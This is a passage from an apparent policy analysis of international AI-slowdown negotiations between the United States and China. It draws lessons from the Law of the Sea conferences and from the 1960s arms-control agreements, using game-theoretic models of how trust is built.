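It is less clear that the United States would carry out the threat. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the loosening of American controls to fear of a trade conflict. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how China has responded to American restrictions by using its control over rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Rhodium Group expects neither of the two policies it describes to win completely, partly because American officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

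The US Commerce Department closed one of the largest loopholes in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese developers' access to American chips in overseas data centres. That makes the threat of further action more credible. But a restriction the United States adopts for its own reasons can influence a negotiation only if the United States is willing to lift it, and some of the strongest supporters of strict controls don't plan to do so. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of this approach, including Anthropic, think the United States can risk slowing its own development only if controls slow China at the same time. On that view, the controls would stay in place during an American slowdown and might not end when China agreed to slow down too.

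Chinese commentators already suspect that this is the aim. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. Li Yuhua, in an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li expects that model testing, monitoring of computing and outside verification would turn American industry standards into international rules and make it harder for China to catch up. Verification would reassure the United States, but anyone who shares Li's suspicion would see it as another drawback of the deal.

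American analysts also disagree about China's intentions. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep strong commitments as low, and recommends narrow talks with maximum pressure. The Center for American Progress thinks a slowdown would require mutual self-interest, not trust. An opinion article in Townhall says the first American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved nothing because the United States lacked the leverage it has now. Yet six months after those talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A threat is most useful when one side expects to lose from an agreement, and neither leader seems to have expected to lose from that one.

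For the threat to lead to a deal, the American government would also have to want a slowdown. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misjudged what China can do. If Vagle is right, the United States could slow down for a while at little risk, or offer China better terms.

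### What could pay for a limit on AI

Access to chips is the most obvious thing to offer China, since its developers need more of them. But selling China chips in return for a cap on training would also give it the means to break the cap. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the provider could watch for large training runs and cut off a customer who broke the rules, whereas a seller can't easily recall chips.

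The Chinese government may not value the offer as much as Chinese companies do. The National Interest claims that China does not even want the chips the Trump administration has agreed to sell it, and Rhodium Group describes a government trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. Rented computing would fit that policy even less well.

In August 2025, the United States also let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20 per cent (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In Davis's account of farm trade, manufacturers supported an unpopular concession because their own sales depended on it. Nvidia might likewise support an AI agreement that opened the Chinese market, but it has little reason to if it can get permission to sell there without one.

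Tariffs would be easier to exchange because the United States and China both care about them and can restore them quickly if the other side cheats. But a country that slows its AI development for a year can't get the year back if its rival then raises tariffs again, so it would want the trade benefits early. Adding trade to the negotiation would also bring in disputes over rare earths, soybeans and other issues, any of which could hold up the limit on AI. In October 2025, Trump and Xi reached a deal by leaving an issue out. Their one-year truce on tariffs and rare earths didn't change American controls on AI chips, according to *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025).

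The two governments could instead bargain over the terms of the limit itself. Suppose the United States has six times as much computing power as China. If both countries froze their totals, the United States would keep its sixfold lead, leaving China in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. If both had to stay below the same ceiling, China could eventually catch up, which the United States would be reluctant to accept. A limit that let China reduce the ratio to three to one, under inspection, would give each government part of what it wanted. They could agree to this without settling tariffs or any other red line, such as autonomous weapons.

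## The Law of the Sea: four separate conventions, then one package

Governments have written general rules for the oceans twice, using a different method each time. In 1958 they adopted four separate conventions, which states could accept or refuse one by one. Between 1973 and 1982 they negotiated the same subjects again, along with several new ones, as a single package. This is about as close as history comes to a test of both methods on one subject, though the comparison is imperfect because dozens of colonies had become independent in the meantime and wanted different things from the sea.

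### Four conventions in 1958

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a draft of 73 articles in 1956, arranged as one coordinated set of rules. The General Assembly let governments decide whether to put the rules in one convention or several. Eighty-six states met in Geneva for nine weeks in early 1958, divided the subject among committees and adopted four conventions. They put the duty to submit disputes to a court or arbitrator in a separate, optional protocol.

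Each convention needed the consent of 22 states to take effect. The figures come from the International Law Commission's *Law of the sea*.

| Instrument | In force | Parties by October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| High seas | September 1962 | 62 |
| Continental shelf (the seabed off the coast) | June 1964 | 57 |
| Territorial sea | September 1964 | 51 |
| Fishing and conservation | March 1966 | 37 |
| Optional protocol on disputes | September 1962 | 37 |

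States picked the parts that suited them. *Post World War II Multilateral Treaty-Making* (Gamble, 1980) found that after more than twenty years, only 14 states had ratified all four conventions and the protocol on disputes. Britain was among them, but the United States and the Soviet Union were not. The fishing convention did worst, with 21 of its 36 signatories never having ratified it. Nine states had accepted the protocol without joining any of the conventions, even though it covered only disputes arising under them.

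Canada ratified only the shelf convention. Alan Beesley, its ambassador to the later conference, wrote in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (Beesley, 1983) that Canada liked that convention and stayed out of the others because it was planning measures that might have violated them.

Even states that joined the same convention did not always accept the same rules. The high seas convention gave government ships immunity from other countries' jurisdiction only if they were on non-commercial service. The Soviet Union and its allies, whose merchant fleets belonged to the state, made reservations claiming immunity for all government ships, as did Mexico. The United Nations treaty record for the *Convention on the High Seas* lists formal objections from Australia, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands and others, but these did not settle the disagreement.

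The conference also failed to decide the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water in which a coastal state is sovereign. The convention on the territorial sea therefore set out a state's rights there without saying how far from shore they extended. A second conference met in 1960 to settle this and the limits of fishing zones. Its main compromise, a six-mile territorial sea with six more miles for fishing, fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority.

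The shelf convention did define the area it covered, but the limit was not fixed. A coastal state's rights ran to a depth of 200 metres, or further out if the water was shallow enough for anyone to exploit the seabed, so states could claim more seabed as drilling improved.

### From seabed minerals to the whole ocean

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the minerals of the deep seabed should belong to all humanity. He was thinking mainly of nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor that companies expected to mine at a large profit. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was sounding out other governments about a 12-mile territorial sea with a corridor for free navigation through straits. The United States joined the Soviet effort, which grew to include fishing.

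According to Beesley, the major powers wanted a conference limited to a "manageable package" of issues. Developing countries, along with Canada and Norway, objected that this was piecemeal and that the issues were too closely connected to settle separately. They probably also wanted to keep their leverage, because the naval powers badly wanted free passage through straits. If a small early agreement granted it, other states would have much less to bargain with over fish and minerals.

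In December 1970 the General Assembly chose the wider agenda, deciding that the problems of the ocean were closely related and calling a conference on all of them. It also declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind.

By then many governments were dissatisfied with the 1958 rules. Treves notes in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that most newly independent states had not joined the conventions, which the maritime powers had shaped around navigation. Other governments had begun to act alone. Iceland kept extending its fishing limits, until British warships were escorting trawlers through waters Iceland claimed.

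### How 160 states wrote one text

The conference opened in December 1973 without a draft. It held eleven sessions over nine years, and the dates published with Treves's account add up to about 92 weeks of meetings, ten times as long as the 1958 conference. This comparison slightly understates the time the 1958 method took, because legal experts had spent years writing the draft for that conference.

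The delegates agreed early to produce one convention as a package deal, so a state that accepted the articles on straits could still withdraw its support if it disliked the result on fishing. Beesley recalls that the aim was to stop states from joining only the parts they liked, as Canada had done after 1958.

Under a "gentlemen's agreement" attached to the rules of procedure, the conference would not vote on substantive matters until it had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Declaring those efforts exhausted required a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the states at that session. One state could not block a decision indefinitely, as it can in the CCW. In *Negotiating by Consensus*, Buzan called the conference a major international experiment in making decisions this way.

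The possibility of a vote influenced the bargaining long before any vote took place. States with long coastlines formed one group, and landlocked states and others with little to gain from wide coastal zones formed a rival group. Beesley describes the two groups announcing their numbers to each other. Each had more than a third of the votes, so neither could win a ballot and both had to negotiate.

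Most states belonged to several groups, and many groups contained both rich and poor countries. Singapore's delegates were about to join the coastal group when someone pointed out that their country belonged with that group's opponents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan met as a group of maritime powers during the Cold War.

The conference still had far too many proposals. In 1975 it asked the chair of each of its three main committees to write a single draft on that committee's subjects. The chairs could choose among the proposals or write their own text (United Nations, 2014). The drafts had no legal standing, but states now argued over how to change them instead of each defending its own text against dozens of others.

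In 1977 the conference's officers merged the drafts. After that, they would change the text only if a revision had widespread and substantial support. This rule protected finished compromises while seven smaller groups worked on the hardest remaining questions. Much of the bargaining took place in private, unrecorded meetings. Beesley regretted the gaps this left in the history but doubted that delegates would have reached agreement on the record.

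The package rule also delayed routine work. Delegates were so nervous about treating any part of the text as finished that the drafting committee, which Beesley chaired, could not begin checking it article by article until very late. The committee then had to hurry through 6,000 to 7,000 corrections.

In its closing days, the conference banned reservations except where an article expressly allowed them. States could still attach declarations explaining how they understood the text, but these could not change its legal effect. The 1979 draft had no provision on reservations, and Gamble had predicted that states would make more of them than in 1958.

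### Who gave what to whom

The naval powers would not accept a 12-mile territorial sea without a new right to pass through straits. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a territorial sea, but submarines must travel on the surface and aircraft have no right to fly over it. The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. If the states on each side claim three miles, a 15-mile corridor of open sea remains, but if they claim twelve, the territorial seas cover the whole width. More than a hundred straits would have lost their corridor of open sea in the same way.

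Coastal states wanted rights to the fish, oil and gas much further out. The convention lets them claim an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 miles, where they control the resources but other countries keep the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables.

| Group | What it gained | What it accepted in return |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime powers | Transit through straits, including for submerged submarines and aircraft; free navigation in the economic zones | A 12-mile territorial sea; coastal control of resources out to 200 miles; an international authority over deep-sea mining |
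| Coastal states | Resources out to 200 miles, and further where the continental shelf is wide | Foreign warships passing through their straits and economic zones; payments from seabed production beyond 200 miles |
| Island nations such as Indonesia and Fiji | Sovereignty over the waters between their islands | Sea lanes through those waters for foreign ships and aircraft |
| Landlocked states | Access to the sea across their neighbours' territory; a limited claim to surplus fish | The loss of fishing grounds that had been open to everyone |
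| Developing countries as a bloc | A seabed authority with its own mining company; a right to buy mining technology; limits on production | Private and foreign state companies mining alongside the authority |

Some governments had interests on both sides of the trade between navigation and resources. The US Navy wanted free passage near other countries' coasts, but the United States also has long coastlines and gained one of the largest economic zones in the world. That made the trade easier for it to accept.

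*Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, a 1984 book by James Sebenius, calls "navigation and nodules" the central trade. Developing countries would accept the navigation rights the great powers wanted if the great powers accepted international control of seabed mining. The two subjects had little to do with each other, unlike the width of the territorial sea and passage through straits, which would have made little sense to settle separately.

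The mining terms also show how negotiators can use disagreement about the future. Nobody knew whether nodules would be profitable. Sebenius, in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, argues that agreement was possible because the parties had different expectations and attitudes toward time and risk. The text let a mining company choose between a higher charge on production and a lower charge combined with a share of its profits. A company that feared losses could choose the second option and pay more only if it did well, while a government that expected a boom could look forward to its share of the profits.

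### The American refusal and the 1994 repair

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and ordered a review of the draft just before the round of talks that delegates had hoped would be the last. Almost all of his administration's objections were to the mining rules. Companies might have to sell their technology to the authority's mining company, production limits would protect existing mines on land, and the United States had no guaranteed seat on the decision-making body. The administration also objected that other states could later amend these rules without American consent.

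The United States presented 66 pages of amendments. Twelve developed countries, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic states, tried until the last day to find a smaller set of changes that both sides could accept, but failed. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained.

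117 states signed the convention on 10 December 1982, the day it opened for signature, but by July 1985 it had only 20 of the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Almost all the early ratifications came from developing countries, which would have had to run and pay for the new institutions without most of the rich countries.

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General started informal talks on the mining rules. The talks took 15 meetings, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the rules. The agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and gave groups of states with a large stake in mining the power to block decisions. It also reserved a seat for the United States if that country joined. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, twelve years after it opened for signature. China, France, Japan, Britain and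 Russia joined within the next three years.

The negotiators replaced the mining rules without reopening the rest of the package. This was easier because those rules were largely independent of the other parts. Less was also at stake by then, since metal prices were low and commercial mining still had not begun.

The United States has not joined the convention, although it got most of what it wanted. A speaker quoted in *Strange Bedfellows*, on UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the convention, said the 1994 agreement met all of Reagan's conditions. Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block it. In April 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under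 American law, bypassing the authority that his predecessors had helped to redesign.

### Later agreements under the convention

The 1982 convention is very hard to amend, so states have added to it through separate agreements. In 1995 they adopted one on fish that migrate between national waters and the high seas, and it took effect in 2001. A state can join this agreement without joining the convention, as the United States did.

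The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas took much longer. UN discussions began in the mid-2000s, and in 2011 officials agreed to handle four issues together: sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help for developing countries. Poorer countries cared most about sharing benefits and receiving help, while many richer ones cared most about protected areas. States adopted the text in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

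Governments thus used a package again, but a smaller one built on rules they had already settled. It still took about twenty years from the first discussions, so reducing the number of issues was not enough to make the process fast.

### What the package achieved

The package's obvious success was setting the width of the territorial sea at 12 miles, after separate negotiations had failed to fix it in 1958 and 1960. But this probably did not require the whole package. The Soviet and American proposal of the late 1960s had already combined a 12-mile limit with passage through straits, and many states were claiming 12 miles or more by the time the conference began. A treaty on straits, the territorial sea and fishing might have succeeded without covering nodules, but developing countries wanted the seabed included and had the votes to resist a treaty that left it out.

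The rules on disputes are better evidence. Governments dislike promising in advance to obey a court, and most did not join the 1958 optional protocol. Under the 1982 convention, one party can generally take another to a court or arbitrator without its consent. There are large exceptions, including military activities and sea boundaries, but a state can't accept the economic zone while rejecting the dispute system entirely. Gamble had warned that a clause like this would put states off. Most seem to have accepted it because they wanted the rest of the treaty.

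The package also attracted more members. By October 2003 the 1982 convention had 143 parties, more than twice as many as the most popular of the 1958 conventions, and by November 2014 it had 166, including the European Union. In 1980 Gamble had thought the new treaty would probably never enter into force, because only 14 states had been willing to accept all the 1958 instruments. He assumed that a state unwilling to accept one part of a set would refuse the whole set. But refusing the 1982 convention over an unattractive part meant losing the attractive parts too, which was not the case with the separate 1958 conventions.

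Some of the difference has other causes. There were many more states by 1982, and the 200-mile zone gave coastal states a reason to join that they had not had in 1958. Several of the largest economies joined only after the 1994 agreement, so the original package alone did not bring them in.

### How mining held up the rest

Delegates had largely finished the articles on navigation by 1977. Those articles did not become binding treaty law until 1994, mostly because states disagreed over deep seabed mining, which did not yet exist as a commercial industry.

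Along with mining, the way the conference was set up caused delay. In a 1991 article quoted in *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), Sebenius listed four choices that "virtually guaranteed" a long conference: to include nearly every state, to try to decide everything by consensus, to put every subject on the agenda, and to require a single package. He was warning climate negotiators against repeating them. The four reinforce one another, since each extra subject affects more states' interests and consensus gives more states a chance to object.

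Elections can also change a country's position during a long negotiation. American delegates helped write the mining rules under three presidents, but the fourth, Ronald Reagan, rejected them. With separate treaties, he could have refused the one on mining while the articles on straits, which his administration supported, went ahead for ratification.

The 1958 conventions took more than six years on average to enter into force, and after 22 years they still had no rule on the width of the territorial sea. The package took longer to enter into force but settled much more.

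States did not wait for the convention to take effect. *Progressive Development of International Law and the Package Deal* (Caminos and Molitor, 1985) cites a UN count that 54 states had proclaimed 200-mile economic zones by 1983. The negotiations had shown that few governments would object, so coastal states could take their main gain from the bargain eleven years before the convention bound anyone.

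### Gaining the benefits without joining

The United States did the same. In March 1983 Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone and said the United States would respect other countries' zones if they respected its rights. His officials argued that everything in the convention except the mining rules reflected customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they are obliged to. Such rules can bind a country even if it has not signed a treaty containing them.

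This angered many of the states that had made concessions. Elliot Richardson, who had led the American delegation until 1980, also said that the United States could not pick and choose among the treaty's rights and duties. Caminos and Molitor argued that a non-member can rely on rules that were already custom but can't claim new rights that other states created as part of a bargain, and they counted transit through straits as new. Lawyers often look at how states voted to see whether they accept a rule as law, but the conference had settled its articles by consensus, so a state's silence on one article might show only that it had gained something in another. Caminos and Molitor also pointed out that American delegates had themselves described the treaty as a package deal.

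Most of the later practice has gone against them. Treves, a former judge on the Law of the Sea tribunal, thinks it fair to presume that the convention's rules, apart from those that set up institutions, match custom unless someone proves otherwise. American courts have relied on the text too. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Courts already rely on UNCLOS as established customary international law* cites a case about mooring boats off Hawaii in which a federal appeals court used the convention's definition of innocent passage less than three weeks after the convention took effect for its members.

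Staying out still has disadvantages for the United States, though they have not persuaded the Senate to approve the convention. When Iran signed in 1982, it declared that only parties could claim the new right of transit through straits, which matters a good deal at Hormuz. UNCLOS Debate's *Customary international law is no longer sufficient to protect U.S. interests* gives the smaller example that Canada could refuse to let American scientists work in its economic zone. Feinman (2024), writing in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that joining would protect the rights the United States already enjoys more firmly than custom does.

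The United States cannot get every benefit of the 1982 convention through customary law. It has no vote in the seabed authority and can't nominate a judge to the tribunal. An American company that mines the deep seabed under a national permit can't be sure that other countries will recognise its title to the metal. In 1983 Beesley asked how customary law could create an institution, and it seems that it can't.

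A package holds together best when the institutions that provide its benefits can exclude non-members. Free navigation was supposed to be the reward for accepting the mining rules, but other states could not easily withhold it from the world's largest navy. Access to chips, which several AI proposals would reserve for members, would be easier to withhold.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

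Negotiators on the law of the sea had an unusual amount to trade. They could divide the ocean by distance from shore and by use, for example by giving one country the fish in a stretch of water and every country the right to sail through it. Most AI red lines prohibit something for all parties, which leaves much less to trade. Negotiators can raise or lower a cap on computing power, but they can't divide a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons into shares that satisfy different groups.

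Power is also more concentrated in AI than it was at the conference. There, a landlocked state could join with others to form a blocking third, and a country like Fiji could broker a compromise because it had little stake in most of the disputes. Fiji's ambassador, Satya Nandan, worked out the straits package with a British delegate. For limits on the most advanced AI, the consent of the United States and China matters far more than the number of votes. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4 in 1982, but the mining rules could not work without the countries that had the mining companies.

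The United States' refusal to join did limited damage because it mostly followed the other rules and nobody was mining the seabed. The parties could take twelve years to settle the disagreement, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive that long if a state capable of building it stayed out.

The negotiators of the 1970s were also wrong to expect an imminent rush to mine seabed nodules. They wrote elaborate rules for an industry that still did not exist when the convention took effect. Overestimating the technology's pace did little harm, but AI developers are more likely to move faster than a slow negotiation.

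Some of the conference's methods would suit a smaller AI negotiation. Governments could ask neutral chairs to write a single draft, and change it only when a proposal had wide support. They could also put any limit likely to cause trouble in a self-contained part, so they could renegotiate it later without losing the rest.

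## Whether narrow first agreements build trust

Governments that negotiate separate agreements often hope that a small one will build enough trust for a larger one. Psychologists and game theorists have tried to work out when this should happen. The best-known historical case is the series of American and Soviet agreements that began in 1963.

### Osgood's friendly steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that since each superpower responded to the other's military moves, each might also respond to a friendly move, and that this could be a way to end the arms race. He made this argument to a Harvard disarmament group in October 1961, as the student newspaper reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), and developed it the next year in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called the strategy GRIT,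 for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

A government using GRIT starts with a conciliatory step large enough for its rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It announces the step in advance as part of a peaceful policy and invites a response. Osgood advised against asking for anything specific, because a tense rival would probably think the request went too far (Bunn, 2023, *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*). If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If it does nothing, the government keeps taking small steps for some time, since the rival may suspect a trick. If it does something aggressive, the government resists, but not so strongly that the process ends.

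Osgood also wanted governments to spread these steps across different fields and places, including science, trade and culture, according to the rules quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). This fits separate agreements much better than a package deal, because a negotiator who is saving concessions to trade for something else can't also give them away to build trust.

A step small enough to be safe may also be easy for a hostile rival to copy, so a government that planned to cheat later could match each one and wait.

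### When signing an agreement reveals something

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) uses game theory to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They do so through acts that an untrustworthy state would find too risky to imitate, which are known as costly signals.

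Suppose state A thinks there is a 0.4 probability that state B is trustworthy, meaning that B would rather keep an agreement than cheat a partner who keeps it. A trustworthy state always signs the first agreement. If an untrustworthy state signs with probability *q*, A's trust after B signs is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × *q*)

| Chance that an untrustworthy state signs | A's trust in B after B signs |
|---|---|
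| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose state A puts the probability that state B is trustworthy at 0.4, and every trustworthy state would sign the agreement. If every untrustworthy state would sign too, as with a promise that no one can check, A learns nothing from B's signature and its estimate stays at 0.4. If only a quarter of untrustworthy states would sign, B's signature raises A's estimate to about 0.73.

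Whether 0.73 is enough depends on what the states could gain and lose from the next agreement. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses the values below to explain Kydd's model.

| What happens | Value to a trustworthy state | Value to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states keep the agreement | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other state does not | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
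| It keeps the agreement and the other state cheats | −1 | −1 |

If A is trustworthy and its trust in B is 0.4, it can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 from keeping the agreement and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from cheating. A would therefore cheat, even though it would rather cooperate with a partner it could rely on. Two trustworthy states can end up in an arms race for this reason. Once trust passes 0.5, keeping the agreement becomes the better choice. At 0.73, A can expect about 1.2 from keeping it and 0.7 from cheating.

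We can use the same numbers to work out how important the first agreement has to be. Suppose the states make two agreements in turn, and the first is k times as important as the second. An untrustworthy state that keeps the first agreement gives up k. In return, it gets a 0.4 chance of facing a trustworthy partner it can exploit for 2 in the second, which is worth 0.8 on average. It will therefore imitate a trustworthy state if the first agreement is less than 0.8 times as important as the second. A trustworthy state would accept the risk of a first agreement up to four times as important as the second.

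With these values, only a first agreement nearly as important as the second will reliably expose an untrustworthy state. A smaller one can still raise trust somewhat, because some untrustworthy states may refuse it. If trust starts at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the right size is much smaller, between 0.2 and 0.25 times that of the second agreement. In the model, a suitable first step always exists, but negotiators who start with very little trust have to judge its size almost exactly.

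Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so it would have been much less willing to give them up.

### Starting small

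In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson studied partners who can choose how much to risk and raise the amount over time. In the best arrangements he found, they generally start with low stakes and increase them, so a partner who intends to cheat can do so while the other has little to lose. Watson found that two good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

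Narrow first agreements can build trust only if the stakes don't grow too quickly from one agreement to the next. A state that could gain ten times as much by cheating next year will probably comply this year. If governments went straight from a hotline to a ban on superintelligence, good behaviour on the hotline would be poor evidence that a state would honour the ban, because a state willing to cheat would have good reason to wait for the ban.

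Watson's best arrangements reveal bad partners early. In a related 1999 paper, where partners could rewrite the plan as they went along, this took longer. Governments are closer to this case, since nobody can stop them from reopening a plan when they learn more about each other.

Experiments support the general idea that starting small builds trust. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play two rounds of a game in which each player could gain by betraying the other. Players cooperated more when the second round was worth moderately more than the first, and they did better still when they chose this arrangement themselves.

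Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. In each game, players learned whether their own payments rewarded cooperation or cheating, but learned only the odds that their partner was trustworthy, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

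When the first round was worth only a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in it were trustworthy. When the first round was worth twice as much, almost 85 per cent were, but fewer players dared to cooperate. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had been worth something in between, as Kydd predicted.

The effect was much weaker than the model implies. Under the model, trustworthy pairs should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When initial trust was low, they failed to do so between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even after a first round of about the right size. Governments have intelligence services and know each other better than these students, who were playing for a dollar. But the researchers deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation,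 so a single well-designed agreement between real rivals may do less than the theory suggests.

### The failed talks and the treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

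Goodby, a former American arms control negotiator, recounts that President John F. Kennedy decided in April 1961 to keep working for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, and the United States soon followed. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. The two sides were further apart than those numbers suggest, because they had not agreed how large an area the inspectors could search or who would choose them.

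In October 1962, the Soviet Union's deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Some of the messages that helped end the crisis took many hours to reach the other leader. Officials had been drafting plans for a direct line since 1954, but according to PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on disarmament, the crisis finally prompted action. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in April 1963.

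On 10 June, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington asking Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union. He promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban.

The Soviet government stopped jamming Western broadcasts so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered an end to strategic bomber production five days later. On 20 June the two governments signed the Hotline agreement. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each to maintain the line on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

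In early July, Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July and lasted ten days. On 5 August the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (Library of Congress, 2022).

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which both superpowers had recently been conducting on a large scale. It still restricted the two countries much less than a comprehensive ban would have, because they could continue testing underground. It also needed no inspectors, since each country could detect most of the forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive particles from the air. Negotiators had dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have required the two countries to trust each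 other.

### From the test ban to limits on missiles

The superpowers then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, along with small withdrawals of troops from Central Europe. Bunn notes that they consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this a policy of "reciprocal example".

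These cuts were riskier than the Hotline because either government could have broken its word without the other finding out for some time. But they did not require much sacrifice. President Lyndon Johnson told Congress in January 1964 that the United States should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, and he presented the American cut in uranium production as consistent with that principle.

The formal agreements took longer.

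| Agreement | Signed | What it cost the superpowers | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | Almost nothing | Each side could test the line |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | Tests above ground, in space and under water | Each country's own instruments |
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | The option of keeping nuclear weapons in orbit | No inspections in orbit; visits to bases on the Moon |
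| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | The freedom to give nuclear weapons to allies | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Satellites and other national means |
| Interim Agreement on offensive missiles | May 1972 | New launchers for land-based long-range missiles | Satellites and other national means |

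Neither superpower had put nuclear weapons in permanent orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty mainly ruled out future deployments. The Library of Congress points out that many of the treaty's terms follow the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which governments had negotiated before Kennedy took office.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together closely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in 1967. Both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the countries without them made most of the sacrifices. Talks on the superpowers' own missiles were due to begin in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until November 1969.

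The Soviet Union had about a hundred long-range land-based missiles in 1963 and about 1,500 by the time it signed the 1972 agreements with the United States. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each. This limit mattered because both countries were building missile defences and might have built many more.

### Trust or shared interests

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made the most influential case that small conciliatory steps succeeded in 1963. In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), he argued that Kennedy's speech and the responses to it had reduced tension and made agreement possible. On this reading, the steps worked mainly by changing how each government saw the other, so it mattered little that most of them involved only small military concessions.

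Etzioni thought the experiment stopped because it was working too well. The Soviets began offering their own initiatives, which pressured Washington to respond. Passages quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly describe how the administration worried that hopes were running too high, while West Germany objected and an election approached. Bunn writes in an earlier article, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), that Etzioni overlooked further steps taken under Johnson.

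Kennedy may not have been following Osgood's strategy, known as GRIT. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Even if Kennedy wasn't following the strategy, small steps could have built trust without anyone planning them for that purpose.

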